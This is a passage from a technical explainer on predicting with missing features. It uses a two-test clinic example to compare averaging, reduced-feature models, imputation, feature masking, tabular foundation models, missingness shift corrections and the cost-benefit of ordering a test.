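Both are above 1/11, so the clinic calls everyone ill, at a cost of 0.80. The trouble is that 26% is the frequency among everyone. People who are positive on test 1 are more likely to be ill, and so more likely to be positive on test 2. With the frequencies for each test 1 result, the scores become

$$\text{test 1 positive: } 0.42\times0.857+0.58\times0.069\approx0.40$$

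$$\text{test 1 negative: } 0.153\times0.391+0.847\times0.008\approx0.067$$

These are the correct probabilities of illness without test 2, and the cost falls to 0.64. A tree with test 1 at the top would have used these weights already, because the records at each later split all have the same test 1 result. So whether C4.5's averaging works here depends on the order of the splits, even though that order doesn't affect predictions on complete data.

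| Treatment | Score, test 1 positive | Score, test 1 negative | Cost at a ratio of 10 | Cost at a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely result filled in | 0.069 | 0.008 | 2.00 | 1.04 |
| Average given test 1 filled in (logistic regression) | 0.32 | 0.015 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| Averaging with overall frequencies | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Averaging with frequencies given test 1 | 0.40 | 0.067 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

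The last row has the lowest possible cost at every cost ratio. In general, with $x_{obs}$ for the recorded features and $x_{mis}$ for the missing ones, the calculation is

$$P(y\mid x_{obs})=\sum_{x_{mis}}P(x_{mis}\mid x_{obs})\,P(y\mid x_{obs},x_{mis})$$

Josse and colleagues prove that this gives the best possible prediction if the old model is right about complete cases and the chance that a feature is missing depends only on features that are always recorded. If there are too many possible values to list, a program can draw a sample of plausible ones and average the model's predictions over those, which is called *multiple imputation*. A simple way to get the sample is to find complete records that resemble the new case in its recorded features and use their values for the missing ones.

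Averaging needs complete records, but no labels, retraining or access to the model's internals. It is clearly the best option for someone who has received only a finished model. The weights are hard to estimate when many features are missing together, because few complete records may closely resemble the case. The old model's scores also have to be well calibrated, because errors in them carry over into the average. Finally, the program has to average the scores, not the decisions. At a cost ratio of 10, a positive test 2 leads to the decision "ill" and a negative one to "healthy", so a majority vote over the possible results would call everyone healthy, and the cost would be 2.00 again.

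Naive Bayes models need no averaging, because they multiply a separate contribution from each feature and a program can leave out the missing one. In the clinic example, this gives exactly 0.40 and 0.067, because the two tests are independent given the illness. With real tests, the accuracy of the result would depend on how closely they met that assumption.

### Reduced-feature models

A *reduced-feature model* is trained without the missing features. It is the retrained model from the masking audit, applied to cases that lack those features. In the clinic, it learns the probabilities of 0.40 and 0.067 directly. The clinic needs the labelled training data to train this model and has to check its calibration before applying the cost threshold.

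Saar-Tsechansky and Provost (2007), in *Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models*, compared this approach, which hardly anyone used at the time, with predictive value imputation and C4.5's averaging. They took 15 datasets with 270 to 20,640 records and 6 to 40 features, and trained decision trees on a random 70% of each. The training data had no missing values, as in the clinic. In the remaining 30%, they removed the features in the top two levels of the tree, the ones it relied on most. They repeated this ten times per dataset.

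| Treatment | Average loss of accuracy | Datasets on which reduced-feature models did better |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced-feature models | 3.76% | |
| Predictive value imputation | 8.73% | 14 of 15 |
| C4.5's averaging | 12.98% | 13 of 15 |

Losses are relative to the accuracy with every feature available. Some differences were large. On a credit dataset, imputation lost 23 percentage points more than reduced-feature models, and on web-usage data from Priceline, averaging lost 35 points more than they did. The pattern was similar for *bagged* trees, which average many trees trained on random resamples of the data. With logistic regression, reduced-feature models beat imputation on all 15 datasets, though only by 2.6 points on average. They also did best on four business datasets with naturally occurring missing values, by 0.5 to 3.4 points.

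Saar-Tsechansky and Provost explain the results by how well the other features predict the missing one. Suppose features A and B each match the class perfectly. A tree needs only one of them, say A. If A is missing, C4.5's averaging has no other feature to use, because B is not in the tree. Imputation works perfectly because A can be inferred from B, and a reduced-feature model uses B directly.

When the other features reveal nothing about the missing one, averaging does better than imputation. In one example, feature A has three possible values, and the most common one applies to 40% of cases. Among cases with a certain value of feature B, 80% of those with A's most common value are positive, but only 10% of the rest are. When A is missing, imputation fills in its most common value, predicts "positive" and is right 38% of the time. Averaging predicts "negative" and is right 62% of the time.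 Across the 15 datasets, imputation tended to do better where features predicted each other well, and averaging where they didn't. Reduced-feature models did at least about as well as either method at nearly every level of predictability.

The study is still good evidence for reduced-feature models but weaker evidence against averaging. C4.5 uses the frequencies at the split. For a feature at the top of the tree, these are the overall frequencies that misled the clinic. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost acknowledge that C4.5 doesn't estimate how all the features vary together, and they recommend testing a version that does. They also measured only accuracy, which counts all errors equally. At equal error costs, all the treatments in the clinic's table lead to the same decisions, so a study like theirs would find no difference between them.

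### Too many patterns of gaps

Each combination of missing features needs its own reduced-feature model. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ combinations, or more than a million for 20 features. One option is to train each model when a case first needs it, but this delays the prediction and requires keeping the training data available. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost tested compromises that store only some of the models.

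The simplest stores models for the most frequent patterns and uses imputation for the rest. A better rule also considers how much each model would help. For a pattern $f$ that occurs with probability $p(f)$, they estimate the benefit of storing its model as

$$u(f)=p(f)\,\bigl[a_{\text{reduced}}(f)-a_{\text{imputed}}(f)\bigr]$$

where the two $a$ terms are the accuracies with the reduced-feature model and with imputation. On a housing dataset with eight features and 256 patterns, this rule gave considerably higher accuracy than frequency alone. Someone with unequal error costs should use the saving in expected cost instead of the gain in accuracy. If 5% of the clinic's patients lacked test 2, storing a model for them would save 0.05 × (2.00 − 0.64) = 0.068 per person screened. The rule is only approximate, because a model that does without two features can also serve a case that lacks just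 one of them, which reduces the benefit of storing another.

Another compromise, the *reduced-feature ensemble*, trains one model for each feature, leaving that feature out. For a case that lacks three features, it averages the predictions of the three corresponding models, each of which uses C4.5's method to handle the other two missing features. On the housing data, the eight models took about a minute to train, while the full set of 256 reduced-feature models took over half an hour. With three features missing, the ensemble's accuracy was on average 3.3% higher than that of a single tree with imputation, compared with 2.0% higher for bagged trees with imputation and 5.3% higher for the full set. The ensemble's advantage over bagging shrank as more features went missing, because each of its models then had more missing features to handle.

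Real systems often have far fewer patterns than the formula allows. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) uses hospital records to calculate an index of the body's long-term stress, and found only 16 patterns among the index's components. Some patterns had very few patients, with group sizes from 1 to 243, which mattered because the study trained *pattern submodels*, each of which learns only from patients with one exact pattern of gaps. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) also warns that such groups can be too small.

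One way to get more data is to train each model on every record that contains at least the features it needs. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) calls these models *complete-case submodels*. A clinic whose machine broke after training has to work this way, because all its training records include test 2. These models can't learn from the fact that a value is missing, which matters when gaps are informative. *Sharing Pattern Submodels for Prediction with Missing Values* (Stempfle, Panahi and Johansson, 2022) proposes a compromise in which submodels share most of their parameters. A penalty in training discourages each submodel from departing from the shared values unless the data for its pattern justify it.

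### What imputation can do if the model learns from it

The imputation discussed so far happens after training. The theory is much more favourable for the many developers who also have gaps in their training data and fill them before training. Josse and colleagues prove that even filling gaps with a constant works if the developer uses the same constant in training and in use, the gaps aren't informative, and the learning algorithm can fit any pattern given enough data. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, extend this to almost every way of filling gaps, any number of incomplete features and any missingness mechanism. With unlimited data, the predictions are the best possible. Their main proof covers predicting numbers, and they explain that the argument also applies to two-class problems.

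A flexible model can learn a separate rule for each missing measurement, because it can tell which value was filled in. Suppose each patient has three continuous measurements, which define a point in three-dimensional space. If a formula fills in the third measurement from the other two, all patients missing that measurement lie on one surface. Patients missing a different measurement lie on a different surface. Two such surfaces usually meet only along a line, where almost no patients lie, so the model can use a point's position to identify which measurement was missing.

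Yes-or-no features don't leave this trace. Suppose a random half of the clinic's training records had lacked test 2, and the software had filled in "negative" both in training and in use. The new model couldn't distinguish a real negative from a missing result, so its scores would average over the two groups. People who are positive on test 1 and negative on test 2 would get a score of 0.28 instead of 0.069. At a cost ratio of 10, the model would make the right decisions for people without test 2, at a cost of 0.64, but the cost for people with both tests would rise from 0.28 to 0.336. Josse and colleagues recommend treating "missing" as its own category, which removes the problem.

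None of this rescues a model that learned only from complete records. The proofs assume that the model saw filled-in cases during training and learned what they mean. The clinic's old model has a single rule for "negative", and it learned that rule from real negatives. Le Morvan and colleagues show that even a perfect model for complete data, combined with a perfect estimate of the missing value's average, generally doesn't give the best predictions. For one missing feature, the error is roughly

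$$\tfrac12\,f''\,\sigma^2$$

where $f''$ measures how sharply the prediction curves as the feature changes, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the missing value given everything on record. In the $x^2$ example, the curvature is 2 and the variance is 1/12, so the error is 1/12, exactly the difference between 1/3 and 1/4. The old model is therefore safe with filled-in averages if its predictions are close to linear in the missing feature, or if the other features nearly determine that feature.

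The guarantee for retrained models is also limited, because it doesn't cover how much data they need. Le Morvan and colleagues prove that after filling in perfect averages, the best prediction rule usually has sudden jumps, which are hard to learn. They tested how much this matters on simulated data with 50 features, half of the values missing and 100,000 training cases. Combining the perfect complete-data model with perfect averages worked well except where the features were weakly correlated and the outcome had waves or jumps. A neural network trained on the same filled-in data came close to the best possible result every time, so the jumps did little harm in these simulations.

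Both of those methods used information available only in a simulation. NeuMiss, the group's own network, was the best of the realistic methods. It learns to fill gaps and predict at the same time. When missingness depended on the missing values themselves, adding missing-value indicators markedly improved the methods that filled in averages or predicted values. Gradient-boosted trees did poorly, possibly because the simulated outcomes were mostly smooth. The task was to predict numbers from normally distributed features, so this ranking may not hold for classification on ordinary tabular data, where boosted trees are usually strong.

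Decision trees can also learn from missing values without imputation. At each possible split, the training program tries sending the missing values left, sending them right, or separating them from all the recorded values, and keeps whichever works best. Josse and colleagues recommend this method, and XGBoost uses a form of it. The method also depends on having missing values in the training data, which XGBoost didn't have in TabFSBench.

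### Training with randomly hidden features

A developer with complete training data can create gaps by hiding values during training. The finished model can then handle many patterns without anyone storing a separate model for each. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) gives a recipe for neural networks:

1. Each time the network sees a training example, draw a random rate between 0 and 1.
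2. Hide each feature with that probability by setting it to 0.
3. Give the network a second list of inputs that marks which features are visible.
4. In addition, hide everything in 5% of examples and nothing in 15%.
5. Allow up to twice as many passes through the training data as usual.

Because the rate varies, every number of hidden features, from none to all, is equally likely in steps 1 and 2. With a fixed rate, some numbers would be much more likely than others. If a developer hid each of 20 features 30% of the time, independently of the others, fewer than one example in 1,000 would be complete. *Improving Deep Tabular Learning* (2025) points out that complete cases can then be unfamiliar to the model, so having all the features may make its predictions worse. The 15% of examples with nothing hidden protect against this.

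Hiding too much is also harmful. *SHIFT* (2026), a model that predicts patients' survival from genetic data, draws the number of hidden features directly and by default hides at most half of them, because that gave the most consistent results across groups of patients. *MIRRAMS* (2025) found that some extra hiding generally helped, but that performance fell when the gaps in training differed too much from those in use. *MaskTab* (2026), a model for industrial data, learns both to reconstruct hidden values and to predict labels. It gained 1.14% in AUC when extra values were hidden only for the reconstruction task and the prediction task kept its natural gaps.

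This suggests that developers should hide the combinations of features they expect to lose, about as often as they expect to lose them. The clinic would hide test 2 in some of the training records and never hide test 1. If it hid test 2 in half of them and marked the gaps, a flexible model would learn the correct probabilities with and without test 2. With many features, however, one network has to learn a different rule for each pattern of missing features, and it may learn the rare ones badly. Checking the network against a reduced-feature model is worthwhile when a gap affects many cases.

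### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN and similar *tabular foundation models* make it much easier to get a reduced-feature model on demand, because they take the labelled table as an input and need no further training. To predict without test 2, the clinic deletes that column from the table and the new cases, then runs the network. It needs to store only one network and one table, however many combinations of tests are missing.

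As *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) explains, the computation moves from training to prediction. Every prediction uses the whole table, and the computation grows with the square of the number of rows. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs, describes reducing this computation by saving intermediate results for the labelled table, which take up about 7 gigabytes for a million rows. The tests cover tables with up to a million rows and 200 features, or 1,000 rows and 20,000 features. The saved results apply to only one version of the table, so deleting a column means calculating them again. Processing all cases with the same missing features together therefore avoids repeating that calculation for each case.

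The labelled table also has to be available wherever the model runs, which may be impossible if patient records can't leave the hospital that collected them. Prior Labs can convert *TabPFN-2.5* into a small neural network or a set of trees that works without the table and is much faster. But the converted model can't take a new table, so someone who inherits it has to handle missing features by averaging, as with any other trained classifier, or get a new conversion.

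The user can also keep the column in the table and leave it blank in the new cases. TabPFN-3 accepts this and adds an indicator for each empty cell. But the clinic's table contains no examples of people without test 2, so the network would have to rely on what it learned about missing values during its original training. Erol and colleagues tested this arrangement, but their results don't show how the models would have done with the missing columns deleted. When values are hidden at random, almost every case has its own pattern of missing values, so deletion could require a separate pass for each case. A broken machine creates only one pattern, so deletion needs one extra pass.

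Most of the evidence for these models comes from their developers. Prior Labs reports that a single pass of TabPFN-3 outperformed every other model on TabArena, a public benchmark, including extensively tuned ones. This is a good reason to expect strong predictions from the remaining columns, but the result doesn't measure what happens when a column disappears after training. Liang and colleagues trained their own model on synthetic tables in which one missing answer could cause others to be missing, and report state-of-the-art results on 43 classification datasets with missing values. They designed it for training tables that also have gaps, which give a model examples of missing values to learn from. The clinic's table has no such examples.

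When only one feature is missing and the clinic knows which one, deleting its column is safer, because the table given to the network then has the same features as the new cases. An ordinary model trained on test 1 alone is a useful check, and it should do just as well with one yes-or-no feature and 1,000 records.

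## When missing values are unmarked or their pattern changes

The usual remedies for a missing feature depend on knowing which values are missing, and records don't always show this. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a healthcare provider whose records listed only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. Public data put the share of vaccinated adults in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy, without the provider learning of it. A blank in the record could therefore mean "no" or "unknown". If the tested patients were vaccinated at the same rate as adults in the region, at least 59% of those with a blank were vaccinated.

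Suppose the provider then adds a question about vaccination to its intake form. Many more patients are now recorded as vaccinated, and a blank mostly means "no", although nobody's health has changed. Zhou and colleagues call this *missingness shift*. The true features and labels keep the same distribution, but the process that determines which values are recorded changes. They ask how to predict well from the new records when only the old ones have labels.

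### When the gaps are marked

A *missing-value indicator* is an extra input that shows whether a feature's value was observed. Zhou and colleagues prove that with indicators, the best predictor stays the same when the pattern of missing values changes, provided that values go missing independently of everything else or depending only on features that are always recorded.

The two-test clinic shows why. Of 1,000 people, 160 ill and 240 healthy people are positive on test 1. If a random half of them lack test 2, 80 ill and 120 healthy people have a marked gap. If a random nine in ten lack it, the counts are 144 and 216. The probability of illness among those with a gap is 0.4 in both cases, because the chance of a gap multiplies both counts and cancels out. If that chance depended on age, and age were always recorded, it would cancel within each age group. The shift changes how many people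 have each pattern of gaps but not the probability of illness given that pattern and the recorded values, so it is a covariate shift.

This result applies to the best possible predictor, and a particular trained model can still fail. The model needs to be trained on enough old cases with each pattern of missing values and be flexible enough to learn a different rule for each.

### When they are unmarked

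Suppose the clinic records a positive test 2 as 1, and both a negative result and a missing one as 0. Its model was trained on data from when everyone took both tests, but now a random half of people skip test 2.

| Test 1 | Recorded test 2 | Probability of illness before | Probability of illness now |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 1 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| − | 1 | 0.391 | 0.391 |
| + | 0 | 0.069 | 0.278 |
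| − | 0 | 0.008 | 0.040 |

A 1 means the same as before, but a 0 is much weaker evidence of health because it can now also mean that the person skipped the test. At a cost ratio of 10, the old model has an expected cost of 1.14 per person. Using the new probabilities reduces this to 0.488, and also marking who skipped the test would reduce it only slightly further, to 0.46.

The opposite change resembles the new intake form. If the model were trained on the half-complete records and everyone then had test 2, its cost would fall from 0.488 to 0.336, but a model that accounted for the change would reach 0.28.

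More complicated relations between features can make the failure much worse. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, $\nu_1$, $\nu_2$ and $\nu_Y$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and

$$X_1=\nu_1,\qquad X_2=aX_1+\nu_2,\qquad Y=bX_1+cX_2+\nu_Y$$

When $a=-10$, $b=10$ and $c=1$, the best predictor from complete records is $10X_1+X_2$. Because $X_2$ contains $-10X_1$, the two terms nearly cancel, leaving $Y=\nu_2+\nu_Y$, which has a variance of 2. Always guessing the mean would therefore give an average squared error of 2.

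Suppose $X_1$ then disappears from the records and its column contains only zeros. The old predictor becomes $X_2$ alone, or $-10\nu_1+\nu_2$. Its error is $10\nu_1+\nu_Y$, and the average squared error is 100 + 1 = 101, because $X_1$ no longer cancels the $-10\nu_1$ term in $X_2$. The best coefficient for $X_2$ is now 1/101 instead of 1, and even that only lowers the error to about 1.99, from 2 when always predicting zero. The old predictor's error grows without limit as $b$ increases. An empty column is easy to notice, but a column that has gone from 10% missing to 60% missing may look normal.

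### Adapting without knowing the missingness rates

The records alone don't contain enough information to estimate how many values are missing in each set and correct for them. If 25% of patients have a 1 for some feature, perhaps 25% have the feature and nothing is missing, or perhaps 50% have it and half of those cases weren't recorded. Telling which is true requires outside information, such as the regional vaccination figures.

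But the correction needs only the ratio between the old and new rates. Let $q_j$ be the true share of people with a nonzero value of feature $j$, and $m_j$ the share of values that are missing. The share of nonzero values in the records is $(1-m_j)\,q_j$. Because the true share is the same in both sets of records, it cancels:

$$k_j=\frac{\text{nonzero share in the new records}}{\text{nonzero share in the old records}}=\frac{1-m_j^{\text{new}}}{1-m_j^{\text{old}}}$$

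At the clinic, the share of people with a recorded positive on test 2 falls from 26% to 13%, so $k=0.5$. The missingness rate might have risen from 0 to 50% or from 40% to 70%, and the correction is the same either way.

When more values of every feature are missing than before, the correction is simple:

1. Calculate $k_j$ for each feature. This needs no labels.
2. In the old labelled records, set each nonzero value of feature $j$ to 0 with probability $1-k_j$.
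3. Train any kind of model on the result.

The clinic would erase a random half of the positive test 2 results from its old records. A model trained on those records would learn the probabilities in the last column of the table, and its cost would be 0.488.

If fewer values are missing than before, a random draw can't restore the lost ones. For a single yes-or-no feature, though, we can recover the original counts by reversing the calculation. In the half-complete records, 72 of the 160 ill people with a positive test 1 are recorded as positive on test 2. With $k=2$, the true number must be 144, so the other 16 are negative. Doing the same for the healthy people gives the original probability of 0.069. Zhou and colleagues prove that the old labelled records and these ratios determine the new labelled distribution in general, but they have no practical procedure that works for every kind of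 model when some features become more complete.

For linear models they do have one. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model, combines two averages: how the features vary together and how each feature varies with the label. The clinic can calculate the former from the new unlabelled records. The latter needs labels, so it has to come from the old records, and each feature's entry is multiplied by $k_j$:

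$$\beta_{\text{new}}=E\bigl[X_{\text{new}}^{\top}X_{\text{new}}\bigr]^{-1}\Bigl(k\odot E\bigl[X_{\text{old}}^{\top}Y\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The multiplication works because a missing value recorded as 0 adds nothing to the average of feature times label, so that average shrinks in proportion to the share of values recorded. (Anyone implementing this should note that the paper's own formula has $r$, which it defines as $1-k$, where its derivation requires $k$.)

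The theory covers squared error and values that go missing independently of everything else, including each other. For a yes-or-no label, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the probability of a yes, so the result about the new distribution also applies to classifiers. The linear formula only approximates that probability, so its output needs calibration before it is compared with a cost threshold. The ratio is also hard to estimate for a feature that is rarely nonzero, because a small error in its share of nonzero values changes $k$ a lot.

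### Tests of the adjustment

Zhou and colleagues tested both corrections on artificial data and on three public datasets with real features and artificial labels. They deleted values at random, at different rates in the old and new records, so some features were more complete in the new records and others were less complete. The table shows the squared error of linear models on the new records, scaled so that always guessing the mean gives an error of 1.

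| Data | Trained on new labels | Old model | Linear formula | Erasing values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one feature | 0.178 | 1.259 | 0.186 | 0.473 |
| Two features with opposite effects | 0.206 | 1.103 | 0.209 | 0.492 |
| Adult | 0.362 | 0.380 | 0.363 | 0.373 |
| Bank | 0.433 | 0.480 | 0.442 | 0.459 |
| Thyroid | 0.251 | 0.320 | 0.291 | 0.291 |

The linear formula recovered most of the loss on every dataset except Thyroid, where it recovered about 40%. In the artificial cases, the old model was worse than guessing the mean. The gains on real features were much smaller.

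A flexible model sometimes doesn't need the adjustment. With two copies of one feature, an unadjusted XGBoost model scored 0.166, as good as one trained on new labels, because a nonzero value in either copy reveals the answer. But where the features had opposite effects, it scored 0.475, much worse than the adjusted linear model. On all three public datasets, treating every 0 as missing and filling it in did worse than keeping the old linear model.

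The adjustment failed on real hospital records. Zhou and colleagues used 3,006 patients from one hospital and 2,663 from another, training linear models at each to predict death within 48 hours and applying them at the other. The unadjusted models had AUCs of 0.593 and 0.576. The linear formula lowered these to 0.540 and 0.556 and roughly tripled the squared error. Zhou and colleagues note that the hospitals probably differed in more than record-keeping, and that doctors may have chosen tests according to each patient's condition. The data were also a weak test of any method, because always predicting the average death rate gave a lower squared error than even the models trained on the target hospital's own labels. Still, the failure shows that applying the correction where its assumptions don't hold can be worse than doing nothing. The correction is better suited to a sudden change in record-keeping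 at one site than to a move between sites.

### When a gap is a clue

Doctors usually order a test because they suspect something, so the fact that a patient had the test is evidence about her, whatever the result. *Prediction with Missing Data* gives an example from emergency care, where a model predicts serious brain injury from whether a patient takes blood thinners. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to answer the question, so a missing answer is evidence of an injury.

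The same thing happens outside medicine. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (Hanad, Acheli and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that rates organisations' computer security from outside. A check on a mail-security mechanism is blank when the organisation doesn't use that mechanism. On 5,188 records, telling the model which checks applied improved its predictions of the ratings. These blanks are fairly safe to learn from because they depend on the technology an organisation runs, whereas the meaning of a blank that depends on a doctor's judgement can change when the doctors or their instructions change.

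Suppose the clinic's staff can often tell who is ill from how people look, but nobody records what they see. They order test 2 for 90% of the ill people and 20% of the healthy ones, and within each group their choice doesn't depend on the test results. About 53% of the people they test are ill, compared with 3% of the rest. A model with an indicator for whether test 2 is missing learns this difference. For someone who is positive on test 1 and has no test 2, it gives a probability of illness of 0.077, because the missing test suggests that the staff saw no cause for concern. The probability would be 0.40 if the model ignored whether test 2 was ordered.

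Then the clinic changes its policy and gives the same number of tests to people chosen at random. The table shows the expected cost per person at a cost ratio of 10, again without test fees.

| Model | Staff choose whom to test | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the indicator | 0.295 | 1.434 |
| Ignores who was tested | 0.428 | 0.518 |

While the old policy lasts, the indicator lowers the error cost by 0.133 per person. After the change, a clinic using the model with the indicator sends home everyone who hasn't had test 2, and its error cost is far higher than the 0.80 from calling everyone ill. If the chance that the policy has changed is more than about one in eight, the clinic should use the model that ignores who was tested.

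The clinic can build that model from the same records. Among people with the same diagnosis, the staff's choice is unrelated to the result of test 2, so the clinic can use the diagnosis to fill in the missing results in its training data. This recovers the probabilities for complete cases. The clinic can then average over the possible results for each new patient as before.

### What happens when the policy changes

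Rockenschaub and colleagues (2024) examine this choice in general in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*. They note that a policy can change because, for example, a scan becomes cheaper, guidelines are revised, or the prediction model itself influences which tests doctors order. They show that the best predictor is certain to remain the best after such a change only if values are *missing at random* both before and after it, meaning that whether a value is missing depends only on observed values.

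They also simulated 100,000 cases with 50 features and trained models to predict a number. Half the values were missing in training, and a quarter or none were missing in testing. When missingness depended only on observed values, this change did not affect the theoretical best predictor, as expected, but some trained models still did badly. NeuMiss, a network that learns to fill gaps and predict at the same time, repeatedly did worse on complete cases than always predicting the mean. Its training data contained almost no complete cases, because half the values across 50 features were missing. The group's modified version, NeuMISE, passes recorded values through unchanged and performed best on complete data.

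The effects were larger when gaps depended on the outcome. Before the change, NeuMiss and a method that used indicators outperformed the true formula applied to complete data, because the gaps contained information about the outcome. After the change, both methods often did worse than predicting the mean. Multiple imputation that used the outcome during training was among the worst methods before the change but kept its performance afterwards, the same trade-off as at the clinic. When gaps depended on the missing values themselves, however, the best predictor's error rose only slightly, so a change in an informative pattern of gaps doesn't always do much harm.

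Ordinary validation won't reveal the danger, because the held-out records were collected under the old policy, so a model that relies on that policy scores well on them. The simulation study *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (2022) assumes throughout that the missingness mechanism stays the same between validation and use, so its comparisons don't apply once the mechanism changes. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (2023) proposes StableMiss, a method that aims to avoid learning correlations that would not hold under a new pattern of missing values. It outperformed earlier methods in the paper's own tests.

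### Filling gaps to suit the prediction

Another option is to fill in the value that gives the best prediction, rather than the most accurate value. In *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026) tested this idea. Their method starts with an ordinary imputation. While the classifier trains, a network learns to correct each filled-in value, mainly to reduce classification errors, with a penalty for moving far from the starting value.

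The experiments used 36 classification datasets with simulated missing values that differed between training and testing. The table compares the method's accuracy with that of the best of five ordinary imputation methods, chosen for each case after the results were known.

| Change from training to testing | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) | Cases in which it did better |
|---|---|---|
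| 10% missing to 30% | −1.5 | 25% |
| 10% to 50% | +12.4 | 74% |
| 10% to 70% | +8.7 | 67% |
| 30% to 10% | −1.5 | 26% |
| 30% to 50% | +14.3 | 82% |
| 30% to 70% | +10.6 | 82% |
| Completely at random to not at random | +17.8 | 80% |
| At random to not at random | +15.4 | 78% |
| Not at random to completely at random | +13.5 | 80% |
| At random to completely at random | −2.5 | 24% |
| Completely at random to at random | −1.3 | 24% |
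| Not at random to at random | −2.7 | 23% |

The method helped a lot when many more values went missing or when the new gaps depended on the missing values themselves. It usually did slightly worse when the change was small or the new gaps depended only on observed values. In a larger set of 98 datasets, where training and test data had the same kind of gaps, it was on average 0.4 points less accurate than the imputation it started from. It therefore seems useful as protection against a severe change, but not as a default.

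It's hard to explain why the method loses at 30% missing, gains 12 points at 50% and then gains less at 70%. Salvador and colleagues suggest that gaps depending on observed features conflict with patterns learned from other kinds of gap, but they didn't test this. They compared the method only with other ways of filling gaps. Someone who expects half the values to be missing could instead hide more values in training or train reduced-feature models, and the study doesn't show whether task-aware imputation would beat either. All the comparisons use accuracy, so the method's effect when error costs are unequal is unknown.

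The study also found that the accuracy of the filled-in values was only weakly related to the accuracy of the predictions, with rank correlations of 0.16 and 0.32 in its two settings.

### Checks to run

The first step is to find out what a blank or a 0 means in each column. The people who enter the data usually know, and an outside figure can reveal a problem they don't know about, as the vaccination statistics did.

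The next check is to compare the share of missing and nonzero values in the old and new records, one feature at a time. A sudden change in one column suggests a change in record-keeping, but the illness may also have become rarer. At the clinic, the share of positive results on test 2 would fall from 26% to 13% if half of that test's results went missing, and also if the share of ill people fell from 20% to about 4%. Test 1 can be used to distinguish these cases, because its share of positives would stay at 40% if the test 2 results went missing but fall to about 32% if the illness became rarer.

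Training a small model on the indicators alone shows how much a model could be relying on who was tested. When the staff choose whom to test, the indicator for test 2 has an AUC of 0.85 at the clinic, higher than the 0.75 for test 1. The indicator can still be used, but the model then depends heavily on the staff's habits. The clinic should therefore confirm the diagnosis for a sample of recent patients who didn't have test 2. Among 100 such patients with a positive test 1, the model with the indicator predicts that about 8 are ill. If the choice of whom to test has become random, about 40 will be, a difference large enough to show up in a small sample.

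Models are best compared on validation data with values hidden in the pattern expected in use. In *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) chose among three classifiers on 64 datasets of measurements over time, using validation data with either scattered gaps or one continuous gap. When the kind of gap differed from the one in use, balanced accuracy, the average share of correct answers per class, fell by an average of 1.14 percentage points. The loss was negligible with 5% of values missing and reached 2.46 points with 30%. About 80% of the average loss came from cases with scattered gaps in use. Ordinary tables have no such time order, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but hiding values in the right pattern takes very little effort.

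Finally, it helps to report results separately for cases with few and many missing values, because an overall average can hide poor results in one group. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi) studied a method that gives a set of possible answers meant to include the true one 90% of the time. The method met that target overall across hospitals, but its sets included the true answer only 82% of the time for a group of patients with few missing values, whose records look the most trustworthy.

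## Deciding which features are worth paying for

The clinic's costs have so far left out the fee for test 2, because either everyone took the test or nobody could. Usually the clinic can choose whom to test. Turney notes that it makes sense to buy every test with some predictive value if errors cost far more than tests, and to buy none if errors cost far less. Between those extremes, the choice depends on the cost ratio, and at the clinic a change in that ratio reverses which patients should be tested.

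### Whom the clinic should test

A test is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. The clinic can calculate its value for one person in three steps:

1. Find the expected cost of the best decision without the test.
2. Find the expected cost of the best decision after each possible result, and average these costs by how likely each result is.
3. Subtract the second number from the first. If the difference exceeds the fee, buy the test.

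With $L(x,i)$ again the expected cost of predicting class $i$ for a case with known features $x$, the value of an unknown feature $a$ with possible values $v$ is

$$\text{value}(a)=\min_i L(x,i)-\sum_v P(x_a=v\mid x)\,\min_i L\bigl((x,v),i\bigr)$$

A patient who is positive on test 1 has a 0.4 probability of illness. At equal error costs, the clinic would call her healthy, at an expected cost of 0.40. Test 2 has a 42% chance of being positive, in which case the clinic calls her ill at an expected cost of 0.143, and a 58% chance of being negative, in which case it calls her healthy at an expected cost of 0.069. The average is 0.10, so the test saves 0.30, which is more than its fee of 0.25. For a patient who is negative on test 1, even a positive test 2 raises the probability of illness only to 0.391, below the threshold of 0.5. The test is worth nothing for him because the clinic would call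 him healthy whatever the result.

At a cost ratio of 10, the clinic would call the first person ill without test 2, at an expected cost of 0.60. If test 2 were negative, sending her home would still carry a 6.9% chance of a very expensive mistake, so the test lowers the expected cost only to 0.46. That saves 0.14, which is less than the fee. The second person would be sent home without test 2, at an expected cost of 0.67. The test would reduce that to 0.16, saving 0.51.

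The table gives the totals per person screened, with 40% of people positive on test 1.

| Who gets test 2 | Fees | Errors, equal costs | Total, equal costs | Errors, ratio 10 | Total, ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| People positive on test 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | **0.18** | 0.584 | 0.684 |
| People negative on test 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.336 | **0.486** |
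| Everyone | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

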